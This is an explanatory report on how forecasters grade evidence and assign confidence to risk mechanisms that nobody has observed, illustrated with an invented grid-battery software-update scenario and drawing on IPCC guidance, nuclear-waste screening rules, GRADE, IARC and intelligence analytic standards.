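# How to assign confidence to unobserved risk mechanisms in forecasting models

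## What an unobserved mechanism is, and how confidence differs from probability

An unobserved risk mechanism is a causal process that could produce some harm, according to theory, experiment or simulation, but that nobody has yet seen do so in the real world. Forecasters encounter such mechanisms wherever the harm is rare or new, including in sea level projections, power grid safety, military intelligence and forecasts of what advanced AI systems might do. Forecasters usually estimate probabilities by counting past cases. When there are none to count, they still have to decide how to treat the mechanism, including whether to leave it out.

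A forecasting model is a set of stated assumptions and calculations that turns information about a system into probabilities for what the system will do. It can be a climate simulation that runs for weeks on a supercomputer or a spreadsheet that lists five causes of loss and the probability of each.

In the philosophy of science, a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose organized activities and interactions are responsible for it. This is the minimal definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), and philosophers have broadly adopted it. They dropped an earlier requirement that mechanisms work regularly, so that the definition would cover mechanisms that work only once. A process that has never run, and may run only once, therefore still counts if someone can name its parts and describe how each acts on the next. That description gives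 a causal chain from the first trigger to the harm, and each link is a step. A surprise that nobody has thought of has no such chain to examine.

### An invented example: the battery operator

The worked example used throughout this report is invented, including its numbers. A company operates grid batteries, which store electricity and feed it back when demand is high. Its board wants to know the chance of losing at least 100 million euros in the next ten years. The analysts have good records for the known causes, such as fires and storms, and put the chance of such a loss from these causes at 2%.

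Then the engineers propose another cause. All the sites run the same control software, and the company sends every update to all of them. A faulty update could make the sites all switch at once, say from charging to discharging, and the sudden change in power could black out a region. Damage claims would exceed 100 million euros. Nobody has ever seen this happen. The company has sent about 300 updates so far and will send about 300 more over the ten years.

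A forecast of 2% leaves out the engineers' argument. Raising the forecast would mean including a cause with no recorded cases. Each additional percentage point adds at least one million euros of expected loss (1% of 100 million), so the choice matters to the board.

### Degrees of "unobserved"

Some unobserved mechanisms are much closer to observation than others. The closest are those whose steps have all been seen separately but never together in one chain. The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 shows what such a chain can look like. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of Europe's transmission system operators, published the findings of a 49-member expert panel, which traced the outage to many interacting factors. These included oscillations, gaps in voltage control and the disconnection of generators, which together drove up the voltage and set off a cascade. Oscillations and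 generator disconnections are common problems on a grid, but ENTSO-E's president, Damian Cortinas, called this the first known blackout from overvoltage (BBC, *Blackout in Spain and Portugal 'first of its kind', report finds*). Anyone who described this chain in 2024 would have been describing an unobserved mechanism, and a critic could correctly have objected that it had never happened.

A process is one step further from direct observation when people have seen it only in a laboratory. The battery engineers might connect a few controllers on a test bench and watch a bad update make them all switch at the same time. That test would prove that simultaneous switching is possible, but not that it would happen across hundreds of real sites with different hardware and unreliable connections.

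Mechanisms that appear only in simulation are further still from observation. A simulated disaster follows from rules the modeller wrote, so it shows what would happen if those rules were right. The mechanisms furthest from observation are known only from theory. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) discusses one such case, the worry that high-energy experiments at the Brookhaven and CERN particle colliders might threaten humanity, though nobody had seen any part of such a disaster on any scale.

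The steps of a single mechanism have usually been observed to different degrees. In the battery case, faulty software updates are common, while the regional blackout appears only in the engineers' calculations. Describing the whole mechanism by its best-supported step would overstate the evidence for it. Even where people have observed every step separately, nobody has observed whether one step leaves the system in a state from which the next one follows.

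The degree also does not determine how likely the harm is. Suppose an engineer finds an arithmetic error in the load calculation for a new bridge. No bridge of that design has ever fallen, and the case against it is purely theoretical, but the bridge may still be very likely to collapse. Forecasters therefore need separate terms for the quality of the evidence and the probability of the outcome.

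### Two forecasts of 5%

Two forecasts each put the chance of a harm at 5%. The first is based on 2,000 comparable past cases, 100 of which ended in the harm. The second is based on a theoretical argument whose assumptions multiply out to 5%. The probability, meaning how likely the outcome is judged to be on a scale from 0 to 1, is the same in both. Confidence, meaning how well the evidence supports a statement (including a stated probability), is high for the first and low for the second.

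New evidence moves the two forecasters' estimates by different amounts. If the next case ends in the harm, the first forecaster's estimate goes from 100 in 2,000 to 101 in 2,001, which is still 5.0%. Suppose the second forecaster thinks the argument is worth about as much as 20 observed cases with one harm among them (the 20 is itself a judgment). The same case then moves that estimate from 1 in 20 to 2 in 21, or about 9.5%. The philosopher Amanda Askell calls this stability under new evidence "resilience". In a talk extracted in *Ways of describing the “trustworthiness” of probabilities*, she compares a coin that has been tested with a million tosses and a coin that nobody has tested. Her probability of heads is 50% for each, but only the first 50% is resilient.

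Many people would rather not give a single number for the untested coin. Pearl (2013), in *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?*, gives the example of a coin from a gambler's basement, for which one might offer a range of 40% to 60%. Philosophers disagree about whether to use a range. Some hold that thin evidence makes any precise figure unreasonable. Adam Elga argues the opposite, on the ground that someone without sharp probabilities can go wrong over a series of bets. Askell's position is compatible with Elga's, since a person can hold a precise estimate but be reluctant to announce it because they expect it to move. Whichever view is right, someone who reads only "5%" cannot tell which of the two forecasts it is.

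Whether that should change a decision is less obvious than it looks. With 100 million euros at stake, both forecasts imply an expected loss of 5 million. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, concede that in classical decision theory the reliability of the evidence has no direct bearing on the choice, and that most decision theorists think it a mistake to treat the two cases differently. Their reply is that "confidence" bundles together three things, each with its own use:

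- **Reliability of the evidence** is the extent to which a judgment rests on knowledge of the case at hand, as opposed to the analyst's prior beliefs. It matters most where an action needs public justification.
- **Range of reasonable opinion** is the spread of probabilities that the analyst considers defensible. Detailed climate simulations can score well on reliability and still leave a wide range, because different models disagree.
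- **Responsiveness to new information** is how far the analyst expects more study to change the estimate. It bears on whether to act now or wait. The chance of another global financial crisis within ten years is largely speculation, but another six months of research would probably not move it much.

A judgment can have high probability but low confidence, as a case from 2007 shows. Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, briefed President Bush on a reactor that Syria was building at al-Kibar. Hayden had no real doubt that it belonged to a weapons programme, but his analysts could not find the other parts that such a programme would need, so he gave Bush the judgment with low confidence. Bush decided against a strike. By Hayden's account, the low confidence strongly influenced that decision, because Bush's doctrine of pre-emption required an imminent threat. Friedman and Zeckhauser add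 that the reactor was years from producing weapons-grade material, so waiting had little downside.

Friedman and Zeckhauser also tested whether people respond to these distinctions. They gave 223 national security professionals at the US National War College short scenarios, such as a hostage rescue with a 60% or 75% chance that the hostages were in the building, and varied the three parts of confidence independently. Each part separately affected how the professionals judged the proposed action. In a second experiment, 1,000 people without special training could distinguish the three parts when making political forecasts. These results are good evidence that readers can use such information, but weaker evidence about real decisions, and Friedman and Zeckhauser warn against assuming that the effects would be the same size outside a survey.

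The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, once tied its confidence levels to probabilities. In the guidance for its 2001 report, "very low confidence" corresponded to 0 to 5%, according to *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* (2024). Low confidence in a claim therefore meant that the claim was probably false. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) separated confidence from probability in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*. They defined confidence in words, based on the quality of the evidence and the degree of agreement, and told authors not to interpret it as a probability. Under their definition, low confidence in a figure of 5% means that the right figure could well be higher or lower. They also ruled out using "about as likely as not" to express ignorance,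 because the phrase stands for a probability of 33 to 66%.

American intelligence agencies have a similar rule. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Analytic Standards* (2015) forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because senior readers were confused when the two appeared together, as the National Intelligence University notes.

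A forecaster can do everything right and still have low confidence because the available knowledge is weak. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) recommends that every estimate of uncertainty come with a description of the knowledge behind it and the strength of that knowledge. It treats that strength as separate from the quality of the assessment.

### Model uncertainty and deep uncertainty

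Model uncertainty is doubt about which processes and relationships a model should contain, as distinct from doubt about the values of its parameters. The battery analysts face parameter uncertainty when they wonder whether storms will be a little more frequent than their records suggest, and model uncertainty when they wonder whether the faulty update belongs in the list of causes at all. *Probing the Improbable* argues that an analysis therefore gives the probability of an event only on the condition that the argument behind it is sound. The operator's 2% is conditional on the list of causes being complete. Mastrandrea and colleagues caution that experts tend to underestimate this kind of uncertainty.

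Deep uncertainty exists when experts do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model or probabilities. The IPCC's definition also covers disagreement about how to value the outcomes. The battery case would be deeply uncertain if half the engineers put the chance of a blackout at one in a hundred, the other half put it at one in a million, and neither side could show the other to be wrong.

### Omit, include silently, or include with a label

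A forecaster who knows of an unobserved mechanism can leave it out of the forecast, include it without comment, or include it and mark it as unverified. *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users* (Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2023) reviews the history of the IPCC's sea-level projections, which includes rough examples of all three.

Leaving an unobserved mechanism out of a forecast keeps speculation out of the numbers, but readers may assume the mechanism adds no risk. The battery board would read "2%", a figure based entirely on records. The first three IPCC reports, from 1990 to 2001, left rapid changes in the ice sheets out of their projection tables because the IPCC thought a large contribution from Antarctica unlikely within the century. By the 2007 report, the IPCC no longer felt able to say how likely it was. It showed up to 0.17 metres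 of possible extra sea-level rise from faster ice discharge, but left this out of the totals and explained why. Kopp and colleagues think some users may have planned on the incomplete totals anyway. Others noticed the warning, and the United Kingdom's 2009 assessment included a separate high-end scenario for contingency planning.

Including an unobserved mechanism in the total without reporting it separately may well make the total more accurate. The battery board would see one figure somewhat above 2%, but it could not tell how much of that figure came from observed fires and how much from an argument about the software. If the engineers later fixed the software, nobody outside the team would know how much to subtract.

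The IPCC has never gone that far, but its 2013 report did allow for model uncertainty by informal judgment. It presented a range that held 90% of the model results as having roughly a two-thirds chance of containing the true value, and explained this to policymakers in a footnote to a table. Kopp and colleagues looked at five regional assessments that relied on these figures and had no IPCC author on the team. Four treated the range as having a 90% chance of containing the true value, one as having at least a 66% chance, and none as the IPCC had intended. Since readers can miss even a disclosed adjustment, they are very unlikely to detect an undisclosed one.

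Including the unobserved mechanism under its own label keeps its estimate separate from the one for known causes. The battery board would show 2% for the known causes and, on another line, an estimate for the faulty update with a note that nobody has observed the mechanism. The IPCC did this in 2021, when it published one set of projections with medium confidence and a wider set, including less well understood ice processes, with low confidence. But the forecaster then has to defend a number based on little evidence, and readers may dismiss the labelled line or copy the number without the label. An early draft of a sea-level assessment for the state of Maryland put both the higher- and lower-confidence projections in tables. Because readers might miss the difference, the assessment later kept the higher-confidence projections in the main table and moved the others into the text below it.

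## Deciding what goes into the forecast and splitting the mechanism into steps

Once forecasters consider mechanisms that nobody has observed, they soon have more than they have time to analyse. The battery engineers proposed a faulty software update, but a colleague could just as well propose a solar storm or a disgruntled employee. Keeping only the mechanisms that happened to come up would be arbitrary, so forecasters screen the candidates, and it is good practice to record why they drop any.

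### Screening rules for nuclear waste

Some of the most explicit screening rules come from plans to bury nuclear waste, because a repository must work for far longer than anyone has observed one. When the US Department of Energy (DOE) applied for a licence to bury spent reactor fuel and other high-level waste at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, it had to estimate the radiation doses that nearby residents might receive over 10,000 years and longer.

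The analysts started from a list of "features, events and processes", which covers anything about the site that might affect how well it contains the waste, such as cracks in the rock, earthquakes and corroding containers. In DOE's *Yucca Mountain Repository SAR*, the safety analysis report in the licence application, the list of potentially relevant items takes up about 30 pages. *Hazards and scenarios examined for the Yucca Mountain disposal system* describes how the analysts then selected items, formed classes of scenario from them, and developed models to estimate the probability of each class.

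The Environmental Protection Agency set limits on what DOE could consider in a federal regulation, *Are there limits on what DOE must consider in the performance assessments?* (eCFR). DOE's assessment "shall not include" anything with an estimated chance of less than one in 100 million per year. Anything more likely stays under consideration, but DOE need not evaluate its effects if they would not significantly change the results for the first 10,000 years.

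The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which decides on the licence, states the same limit as one chance in 10,000 over 10,000 years. Its rules, in eCFR's *Technical Criteria*, require a technical basis for including or excluding each item. Under these rules, DOE also should not exclude an important parameter just because it is hard to quantify precisely.

The cut-off depends on what the assessment is for. Under the NRC rule that FindLaw reproduces, items with an annual chance between one in 100,000 and one in 100 million count as "unlikely". DOE must leave them out when it assesses groundwater contamination and human intrusion, but not when it assesses the general dose to people nearby.

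The NRC also applies the cut-off to whole classes of events, such as all credible earthquakes at the site. Otherwise, an analyst could divide earthquakes into such narrow types that each one fell below the cut-off. The battery analysts could do the same with faulty updates by splitting them by month, weekday and weather.

### Excluding a mechanism without knowing its probability

To exclude a mechanism for being too unlikely, a forecaster needs to know its probability, which is unknown for an unobserved mechanism. Suppose the battery board ignores any cause that adds less than 0.1 percentage points to the 2% forecast. With 300 updates to come, the analysts could leave out the faulty update only if each update had less than about one chance in 300,000 of causing a blackout. The 300 updates sent so far without a blackout are too few to show that the risk is that low.

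Sometimes the forecaster can avoid the problem by finding an upper limit, which is often easier to defend than an estimate. If all the battery sites together could shift only 50 megawatts, and the grid routinely survives the loss of a 1,000-megawatt power station, the engineers could dismiss the regional blackout without knowing how often updates fail. An upper limit can also settle the test of material effect. A fire that can destroy at most 2 million euros of equipment cannot by itself cause a loss of 100 million, whatever its probability.

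The NRC does not require a probability for human intrusion into the repository. According to the eCFR text, neither the historic nor the geologic record allows anyone to estimate the chance that people will break in many hundreds or thousands of years from now. DOE must instead assume an intrusion and assess, separately from the main analysis, how well the repository would withstand it. The battery operator could likewise assume that every site switches at once and simulate the effect on the grid. The simulation would be useful, but it would not give the board the number it asked for.

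If none of these approaches works, the mechanism should stay on the list. A missing probability is not evidence of a low one.

### When is a mere possibility worth considering?

A list of everything that nobody can rule out will still be very long. Sven Ove Hansson's *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (2005) studies this problem in debates about nanotechnology, where critics and enthusiasts both relied on what the technology might one day do. Hansson uses the term "mere possibility argument" for an argument that draws a conclusion only from the fact that an action could have a certain consequence.

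Such arguments are not always bad. Hansson imagines a visitor to an arms factory who picks up a newly finished pistol, holds it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. Someone warns him that it could be loaded. He should obviously listen, even though there is no reason to think it is. But people can make such an argument against almost anything, since almost any action could start a social conflict that eventually leads to war. People also tend to consider only the possibilities that someone has already raised, or to pick the ones that suit their existing opinion.

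Hansson proposes two tests. In one, the test of alternative effects, a kind of symmetry test, the forecaster looks for an equally good story in which the same cause has the opposite effect. For example, armies might use insect-sized flying robots to attack. But they might also use them to gather intelligence, and if countries that know more about each other are less likely to fight, the robots could prevent wars. Hansson does not decide which story is better. He values the test because it makes people examine the assumptions behind both.

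The test of alternative causes is to check whether the harm would be just as plausible without the supposed cause. Some critics feared a "nano divide" between people with and without access to nanotechnology. Any useful new technology could create such a divide, so Hansson concludes that the fear is not specific to nanotechnology.

Hansson designed these tests for decisions about whether to do something. A forecaster has to adapt them, because an opposite effect matters only if it changes the quantity in the forecast. In the battery case, the shared software might also let all the sites deliver power together and stop a blackout that somebody else had caused. This effect is plausible, but it does not offset the engineers' concern, because the company would not have had to pay for that blackout. It might offset the concern in a grid regulator's forecast of blackouts. The engineers' argument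 also passes the test of alternative causes, since one bad update could not switch all the sites if each ran different software.

Passing these tests does not show that a mechanism is likely. Betz (2016), in *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making*, considers symmetry arguments weak and preliminary because more detailed work will make them obsolete. Hansson calls his tests only a first beginning and says they should not override better information about how plausible the effects are. The tests are most useful for deciding which mechanisms to study in more detail.

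### Possible, or just not refuted?

People often call something possible when they mean only that nobody has ruled it out, either because it survived serious attempts at refutation or because nobody has looked. The philosopher Gregor Betz wants forecasters to keep these cases apart. He calls a possibility "verified" once someone has shown that it is consistent with what is known, and "falsified" once someone has shown that it is false given what is known. People have stated many claims that nobody has verified or falsified. In *What's the worst case?* (2010), Betz argues that scientists should use such distinctions to convey uncertain knowledge about the future, particularly about climate change.

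Here, "verified" means only that someone has shown the event could happen. Even this standard is hard to meet. Katzav (2023), in *Epistemic possibilities in climate science*, explains that climate models cannot easily meet it because they contain simplifications known to be false, so getting a result from such a model does not show that the result is consistent with everything known. The same objection applies to almost any simulation, including the battery engineers' simulation of the grid.

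Katzav thinks Betz asks for too much. He points out that climate scientists require less before accepting that something is possible, for instance when they study whether tall ice cliffs in Antarctica could collapse. He defines a claim as possible if nobody knows it to be false and it is consistent with at least approximately correct knowledge of how the system basically works, including its laws and mechanisms. To meet the second condition, someone has to show how something like the known mechanisms could bring the event about. A simplified grid model can therefore show that a blackout is possible, as long as it represents the grid's protection systems roughly as they are.

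Katzav's standard seems better for screening. Betz's would exclude almost every mechanism known only from simulation, and those are often the ones a forecaster most needs to examine. But Katzav's still requires a detailed account of how the harm would happen. A forecaster could then drop the falsified mechanisms and record why, analyse the ones that meet Katzav's standard, and list the rest without numbers until someone has examined them.

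Researchers also dispute whether a mechanism that passes should get a probability at all. *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science*, a later paper by Katzav, argues that predictions from the most complex climate models should usually be stated as possibilities, because nobody can reliably tell what the models' past successes imply about their uncertain predictions. His example is the collapse of a major system of Atlantic currents. Models from around 2010 could simulate a collapse this century only if researchers added about ten times as much fresh water as the best estimates of what had caused past collapses. The models clearly had a large error, but nobody had a sound way to work out how it affected their forecasts.

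Katzav is answering Corey Dethier's *Against possibilist interpretations of climate models*. Dethier argues that earlier versions of this argument justify at most a case-by-case choice between possibilities and probabilities. The case-by-case view is more practical for a forecaster advising a board, because the board has to decide whether to set money aside, and knowing only that something is possible does not help it choose an amount. But Katzav's example is a good reason to be suspicious of any probability taken directly from a simulation.

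### Mechanisms that would lower the risk

Unobserved mechanisms can also reduce harm. Suppose the battery company has just installed sensors that should shut down an overheating battery before it catches fire. They worked in the laboratory but have not yet been needed at any site. If they work as intended, the 2% forecast is too high, because it comes from records of fires at sites without them.

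Analysts who include the faulty update but ignore the sensors will bias the forecast upwards. Under the NRC's rules, the items that DOE considers should represent both beneficial and harmful effects. One of the beneficial examples is sorption, in which rock takes up radioactive material and so slows its escape.

The sensors should have their own entry and label in the forecast, like the faulty update. Leaving out unproven protection biases a forecast in a known direction. There is a case for leaving it out of a safety assessment, where doing so gives the builder a safety margin, but the board can add its own margin to the forecast if it wants one.

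### Splitting the mechanism into steps

"A faulty update could black out the region" is too large a claim to assess all at once. Forecasters usually write out the chain of causes and examine each step separately.

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, define risk modelling as building scenarios that trace the causal steps from a hazard to a harm, then estimating how likely and how severe the outcomes are. They consider both parts necessary because analysts need the scenarios for a comprehensive picture of the risk and the estimates to make real trade-offs.

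The probability that a whole chain happens is the probability of the first step, times the probability of the second given that the first has happened, and so on. For three steps A, B and C:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The probability assigned to step C is the probability of C in the situation that A and B have created, which may be very different from the probability of C in general. This condition is easy to overlook.

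Before putting numbers into the formula, the forecaster should record what people have observed at each step, where, and at what scale. For the battery company, the record looks like this:

| Step | What people have observed | Where and at what scale | What nobody has observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A faulty update passes testing | 3 of 300 past updates | The company's own sites, in normal operation | A fault of this kind that switched the sites |
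| 2. The fault makes the sites switch in step | 2 of 10 bench trials | A few controllers on a test bench | The same thing across hundreds of real sites |
| 3. Grid protection fails to contain the sudden change in power | Nothing outside a simulation | A computer model of the regional grid | Any real grid facing this kind of disturbance |

(The example treats it as settled that a regional blackout would lead to claims of more than 100 million euros.)

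The table lets the engineers check whether the steps fit together, which is hard to see from the overall claim. The 3 faulty updates were the ones that happened to slip through testing. If the engineers chose especially dangerous faults for their 10 bench trials, 2 in 10 is too high for the faults that get through. They should check what the 3 real faults did. If all 3 only put the wrong date in a maintenance log, they provide little evidence about faults that could switch a battery.

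Step 3 needs particular care because simulations produce numbers that look like observations. For example, 40 of 1,000 simulated disturbances might end in a blackout. That 4% depends on which disturbances and grid conditions the modeller chose to run, so it is not an observed frequency like 3 in 300.

The forecaster also has to keep track of units. Step 1 is a rate per update, but the board wants to know the risk over ten years, during which the company will send about 300 updates. If each update had a one in 10,000 chance of causing a blackout, independently of the others, the chance of at least one blackout over ten years would be about 3%, which is more than the chance from all the known causes together.

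### Three ways to get the multiplication wrong

The most common mistake is to treat the steps as independent when they are not. Suppose three steps each have a 10% chance of happening. If they are independent, the chance of all three happening is 0.1%. But if one underlying condition causes all of them, so that they happen together or not at all, the chance is 10%.

In the battery case, suppose grid protection would fail to contain the disturbance in 1% of all hours, but in 10% of hours on quiet spring nights, when fewer large power stations are running. If the company sends its updates only on those nights, to avoid disturbing customers, step 3 should use 10%. Dependence between steps can also lower the risk. A fault bad enough to switch every site may be the kind that testing catches most easily, in which case the faults that get through are milder than average. Touzet and colleagues found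 that published work on quantifying AI risk tends to overlook dependence between events.

Forecasters also forget other routes to the same harm. An expired security certificate or a wrong time signal could disconnect all the battery sites at the same moment, without a faulty update. The three steps therefore give only the probability of a blackout caused by a faulty update, and the board would be wrong to read it as the probability of a blackout from any cause.

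It is difficult, if not impossible, to estimate how much the missing routes add, as *Risk-Informed Changes to the Licensing Basis*, a lecture on nuclear reactor safety, points out about any contribution nobody has analysed. Working backwards from the harm helps, because asking "what could make all the sites switch at once?" brings up causes that "what could a bad update do?" does not. Engineers call working backwards fault tree analysis and working forwards event tree analysis. Even using both will miss some causes. A single chain drawn up in 2024 would probably have left out some of the causes of the blackout in Spain and Portugal.

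The remaining error is to multiply many cautious guesses until the answer is too small. People are reluctant to say that a step is almost certain, so they write 90% where 99% would be right. Each guess looks reasonable on its own, but ten steps at 90% multiply to about 35%, while ten steps at 99% multiply to about 90%.

An analyst could do this to the battery estimate by dividing step 2 into five smaller steps (the sites download the update, install it, activate the faulty part, and so on) and giving each a noncommittal 50%. The product is about 3%, yet the engineers saw the controllers switch together in 2 of 10 trials, or 20%. The bench trials have weaknesses too, but the gap is large enough that the analyst should reconsider the five guesses before trusting their product. Joe Carlsmith's estimate of the risk from advanced AI multiplies the probabilities of six premises, so it could be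 too low for the same reason. The bias can also go the other way. If a safety engineer doubles each of three probabilities to be careful, the product is eight times too high.

Very small products are also suspect because the analyst may have drawn the chain wrongly or made an arithmetic error. Six steps at 1% each multiply to one in a trillion, and the chance of such a mistake is far greater than that. *Probing the Improbable* argues that an estimate is suspect whenever it is much smaller than the chance of a flaw in the argument. Likewise, if an analyst screens out a mechanism because six guesses multiply to less than one in 100 million, the exclusion is only as reliable as those guesses.

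A single overall judgment, which some people prefer because of these errors, can contain all the same errors, and they are harder to find. If an engineer says "about 3%" and a colleague says "almost zero", they have little to discuss until they know which step they disagree about. The steps don't need to be more detailed than the evidence, though. If people have observed two steps together, it is usually better to keep them as one.

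Splitting the mechanism also shows which step adds the most uncertainty to the forecast. If the engineers could defend anything from 1% to 50% for step 3, the final answer varies by a factor of 50, however well they know the other steps. If they search the records again and find 4 faulty updates instead of 3, the answer rises by only a third. They still need to grade the evidence for each step before deciding where to look next, but the table already gives them reason to talk to the grid operator before running more bench trials. They may also be able to reduce the risk without settling step 3. If the company sent each update to a tenth of its sites and waited a day before continuing, a faulty update could no longer switch all the sites at once.

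## Grading the evidence for each step

The battery company's table lists what people have observed at each step, but not how far the board should trust each entry. The entries come from company records, bench trials and a simulation, which are hard to compare directly. An evidence grade puts them on one scale. Climate scientists, doctors, toxicologists, engineers and intelligence analysts all use such scales. The scales differ most in how they treat a step that theory supports but nobody has observed.

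A rater needs a precise claim before choosing a grade. Step 1 could be stated as "Faulty updates sometimes pass testing" or as "1% of updates carry a fault that could switch every site." The company's records strongly support the weaker claim but provide very little evidence about the stronger one. Two raters grading different claims will give different grades even if they agree about all the evidence.

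### The IPCC grid

IPCC authors base their confidence on evidence and agreement, and Mastrandrea and colleagues offer three ratings for each. Evidence is limited, medium or robust, depending on its type, amount, quality and consistency. Agreement is low, medium or high. The nine combinations form a grid, in which confidence increases with stronger evidence and greater agreement. Authors then choose one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high.

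The grid has nine cells but the scale has only five levels, so the conversion takes judgment, and two author teams may give the same cell different levels. Each team must write a "traceable account" of how it weighed the evidence. Mastrandrea and colleagues also suggest that each member write down a rating before the group discusses it, because groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it.

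Theory and understanding of the mechanism count as evidence in this system, alongside data and models. But if scientists know little about the processes behind a quantity, or cannot measure them, authors should not assign a level of confidence. Instead, they report the ratings for evidence and agreement, such as "limited evidence, medium agreement", and explain what the quantity depends on. If they know only its direction or order of magnitude, they can give a level of confidence without a probability.

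The likelihood terms form a separate scale, on which each term stands for a range of probabilities:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Under the guidance, authors who give the probability of an event should have high or very high confidence. This standard is hard to meet when forecasting an unobserved mechanism, because the forecaster usually has only a rough probability and weak evidence for it.

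Under the guidance, authors should rate a finding separately from any other finding it depends on, a rule that suits causal chains well. The battery engineers could have high confidence that a regional blackout would cost more than 100 million euros, but very little confidence that a faulty update would ever cause one. A single grade for both would hide their high confidence about the cost.

### Marking evidence down and up

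Doctors often use a system called GRADE to rate the evidence that a treatment works. The four grades are "high", "moderate", "low" and "very low". Randomized trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance, usually start at "high", and observational studies at "low".

The rater then looks for reasons to mark the evidence down. IPCC's *Background material* (2026), a paper for a workshop on assessment methods, lists the five that GRADE users typically consider:

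- **Risk of bias:** the studies had flaws that could distort their results.
- **Inconsistency:** different studies found different effects.
- **Indirectness:** the studies covered other patients, treatments or outcomes than the ones in question.
- **Imprecision:** the studies were too small to give a narrow range.
- **Publication bias:** researchers may have left disappointing results unpublished.

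A rater can also mark observational evidence up if the effect is very large, if it grows with the dose, or if the likely biases would have made it look smaller than it is. The evidence linking smoking to lung cancer meets the first two conditions, because heavy smokers have many times the risk of non-smokers and the risk rises with the number of cigarettes smoked.

GRADE does not raise its rating of evidence because a mechanism is convincing. It treats results from animals or the laboratory as indirect evidence, which lowers the rating. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial showed around 1990 that medicine has good reason to be strict. Doctors had observed that extra heartbeats after a heart attack went with a higher risk of sudden death, and that certain drugs suppressed those heartbeats, so giving the drugs seemed sensible. In the trial, two of the drugs suppressed the extra heartbeats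 but increased deaths. Of the 755 patients taking them, 63 died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo.

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, gives more weight to evidence about mechanisms. It classifies substances and other agents by the strength of the evidence that they can cause cancer. Group 1 is "carcinogenic to humans", Group 2A "probably carcinogenic", Group 2B "possibly carcinogenic" and Group 3 "not classifiable". Experts rate the evidence from people, animals and mechanisms separately, then combine the ratings.

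Evidence about a mechanism can raise a substance's classification, as it did for ethylene oxide, a gas that hospitals use to sterilize equipment. Studies of exposed workers gave only limited evidence of cancer, while animal studies gave sufficient evidence. That combination would normally put a substance in Group 2A, but in 1994 IARC placed ethylene oxide in Group 1 because it reacts directly with DNA and exposed workers had more chromosome damage in their blood cells. Early steps of the mechanism had therefore been observed in people, and the final step, cancer, in animals.

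Mechanistic evidence counts for less on its own. Under IARC's current rules, strong mechanistic evidence without enough evidence of cancer in people or animals usually leads only to Group 2B. "Strong" also requires experimental results, so an untested theory would not qualify. The groups describe the strength of the evidence, not the size of the risk, so a Group 1 substance can be less dangerous at ordinary doses than one in Group 2A.

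### Grading links in a chain

Toxicologists often have to judge whether a chemical could cause a harm that nobody has seen it cause. To do this, they describe an adverse outcome pathway, a chain of events that runs from the chemical's first effect on a molecule to the final harm. In one pathway for skin allergy, a chemical binds to proteins in the skin, nearby cells react and alert the immune system, immune cells multiply, and later contact with the chemical causes a rash.

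Guidance from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) asks raters to judge three things about such a pathway:

- **Biological plausibility** is how well scientists understand why one event should lead to the next. Raters judge it for each link.
- **Essentiality** is whether blocking an event stops the later ones. Raters judge it from experiments on the events themselves.
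- **Empirical support** is whether the data fit the order of the chain. For each link, the earlier event should appear sooner, at lower doses and at least as often as the later one.

Plausibility carries the most weight, followed by essentiality. A well-understood link can therefore receive a good overall rating even when the data are limited, but its low rating for empirical support remains visible.

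The test of essentiality would help the battery engineers check whether the update caused the controllers to switch together. The controllers did so twice in bench trials, but they could have been reacting to a shared power supply. If they still switched together after the engineers blocked the faulty instruction, the engineers would know that their chain was wrong.

### Checklists, scores and analysts' judgment

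Flage and Aven (2009), in *Expressing and Communicating Uncertainty in Relation to Quantitative Risk Analysis*, offer a checklist for grading the knowledge behind a probability. Raters ask whether the assumptions are reasonable, whether reliable data exist, whether experts agree, and whether people understand the process well enough to build accurate models. The knowledge is strong only if the answer to every relevant question is yes. It is weak if the assumptions are strong simplifications, the data are missing or unreliable, the experts disagree, or the process is poorly understood. Cases in between are moderate.

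Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz developed a more detailed system called NUSAP, which stands for numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. The pedigree describes where a number came from. In a common version, raters score four qualities from 0 to 4: how closely the thing measured matches the thing of interest, how much direct data there is, how sound the method is, and how well anyone has checked the result against independent measurements.

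Suppose the battery engineers score the 4% from their grid simulation. It represents the right kind of event fairly closely (3), comes from a model instead of measurements (2), uses an accepted method (3), and has never been checked against a real disturbance (0). The average is 2 out of 4, which looks respectable. Under Flage and Aven's checklist, the same evidence would be rated weak because there are no data on the event. The average doesn't show that the check is missing, so it is safer to report all four scores, as many NUSAP users do.

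American intelligence analysts have the most freedom in assigning confidence. ICD 203, *Analytic Standards*, tells them to keep confidence and likelihood in separate sentences. It bases confidence on the logic and evidence behind a judgment, including the quality and quantity of the sources, and on the analysts' understanding of the topic, but it does not define the levels. National Intelligence Estimates, the agencies' most authoritative joint assessments, have included their own definitions. In these, high confidence generally means that the information is of high quality or that the nature of the issue makes a solid judgment possible. Analysts can therefore be highly confident with few sources if they can reason their way to the answer.

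### What a theory can earn by itself

Suppose theory supports a step, but nobody has tested it in a laboratory or observed it in the world. The scales would treat it roughly as follows:

| Scale | Likely grade from theory alone | Why |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC grid | Up to medium confidence | High agreement can partly offset limited evidence |
| GRADE | Very low, if the rater gives a grade at all | Grades start from studies of outcomes |
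| IARC | Usually Group 3 | A strong rating for mechanism requires experiments |
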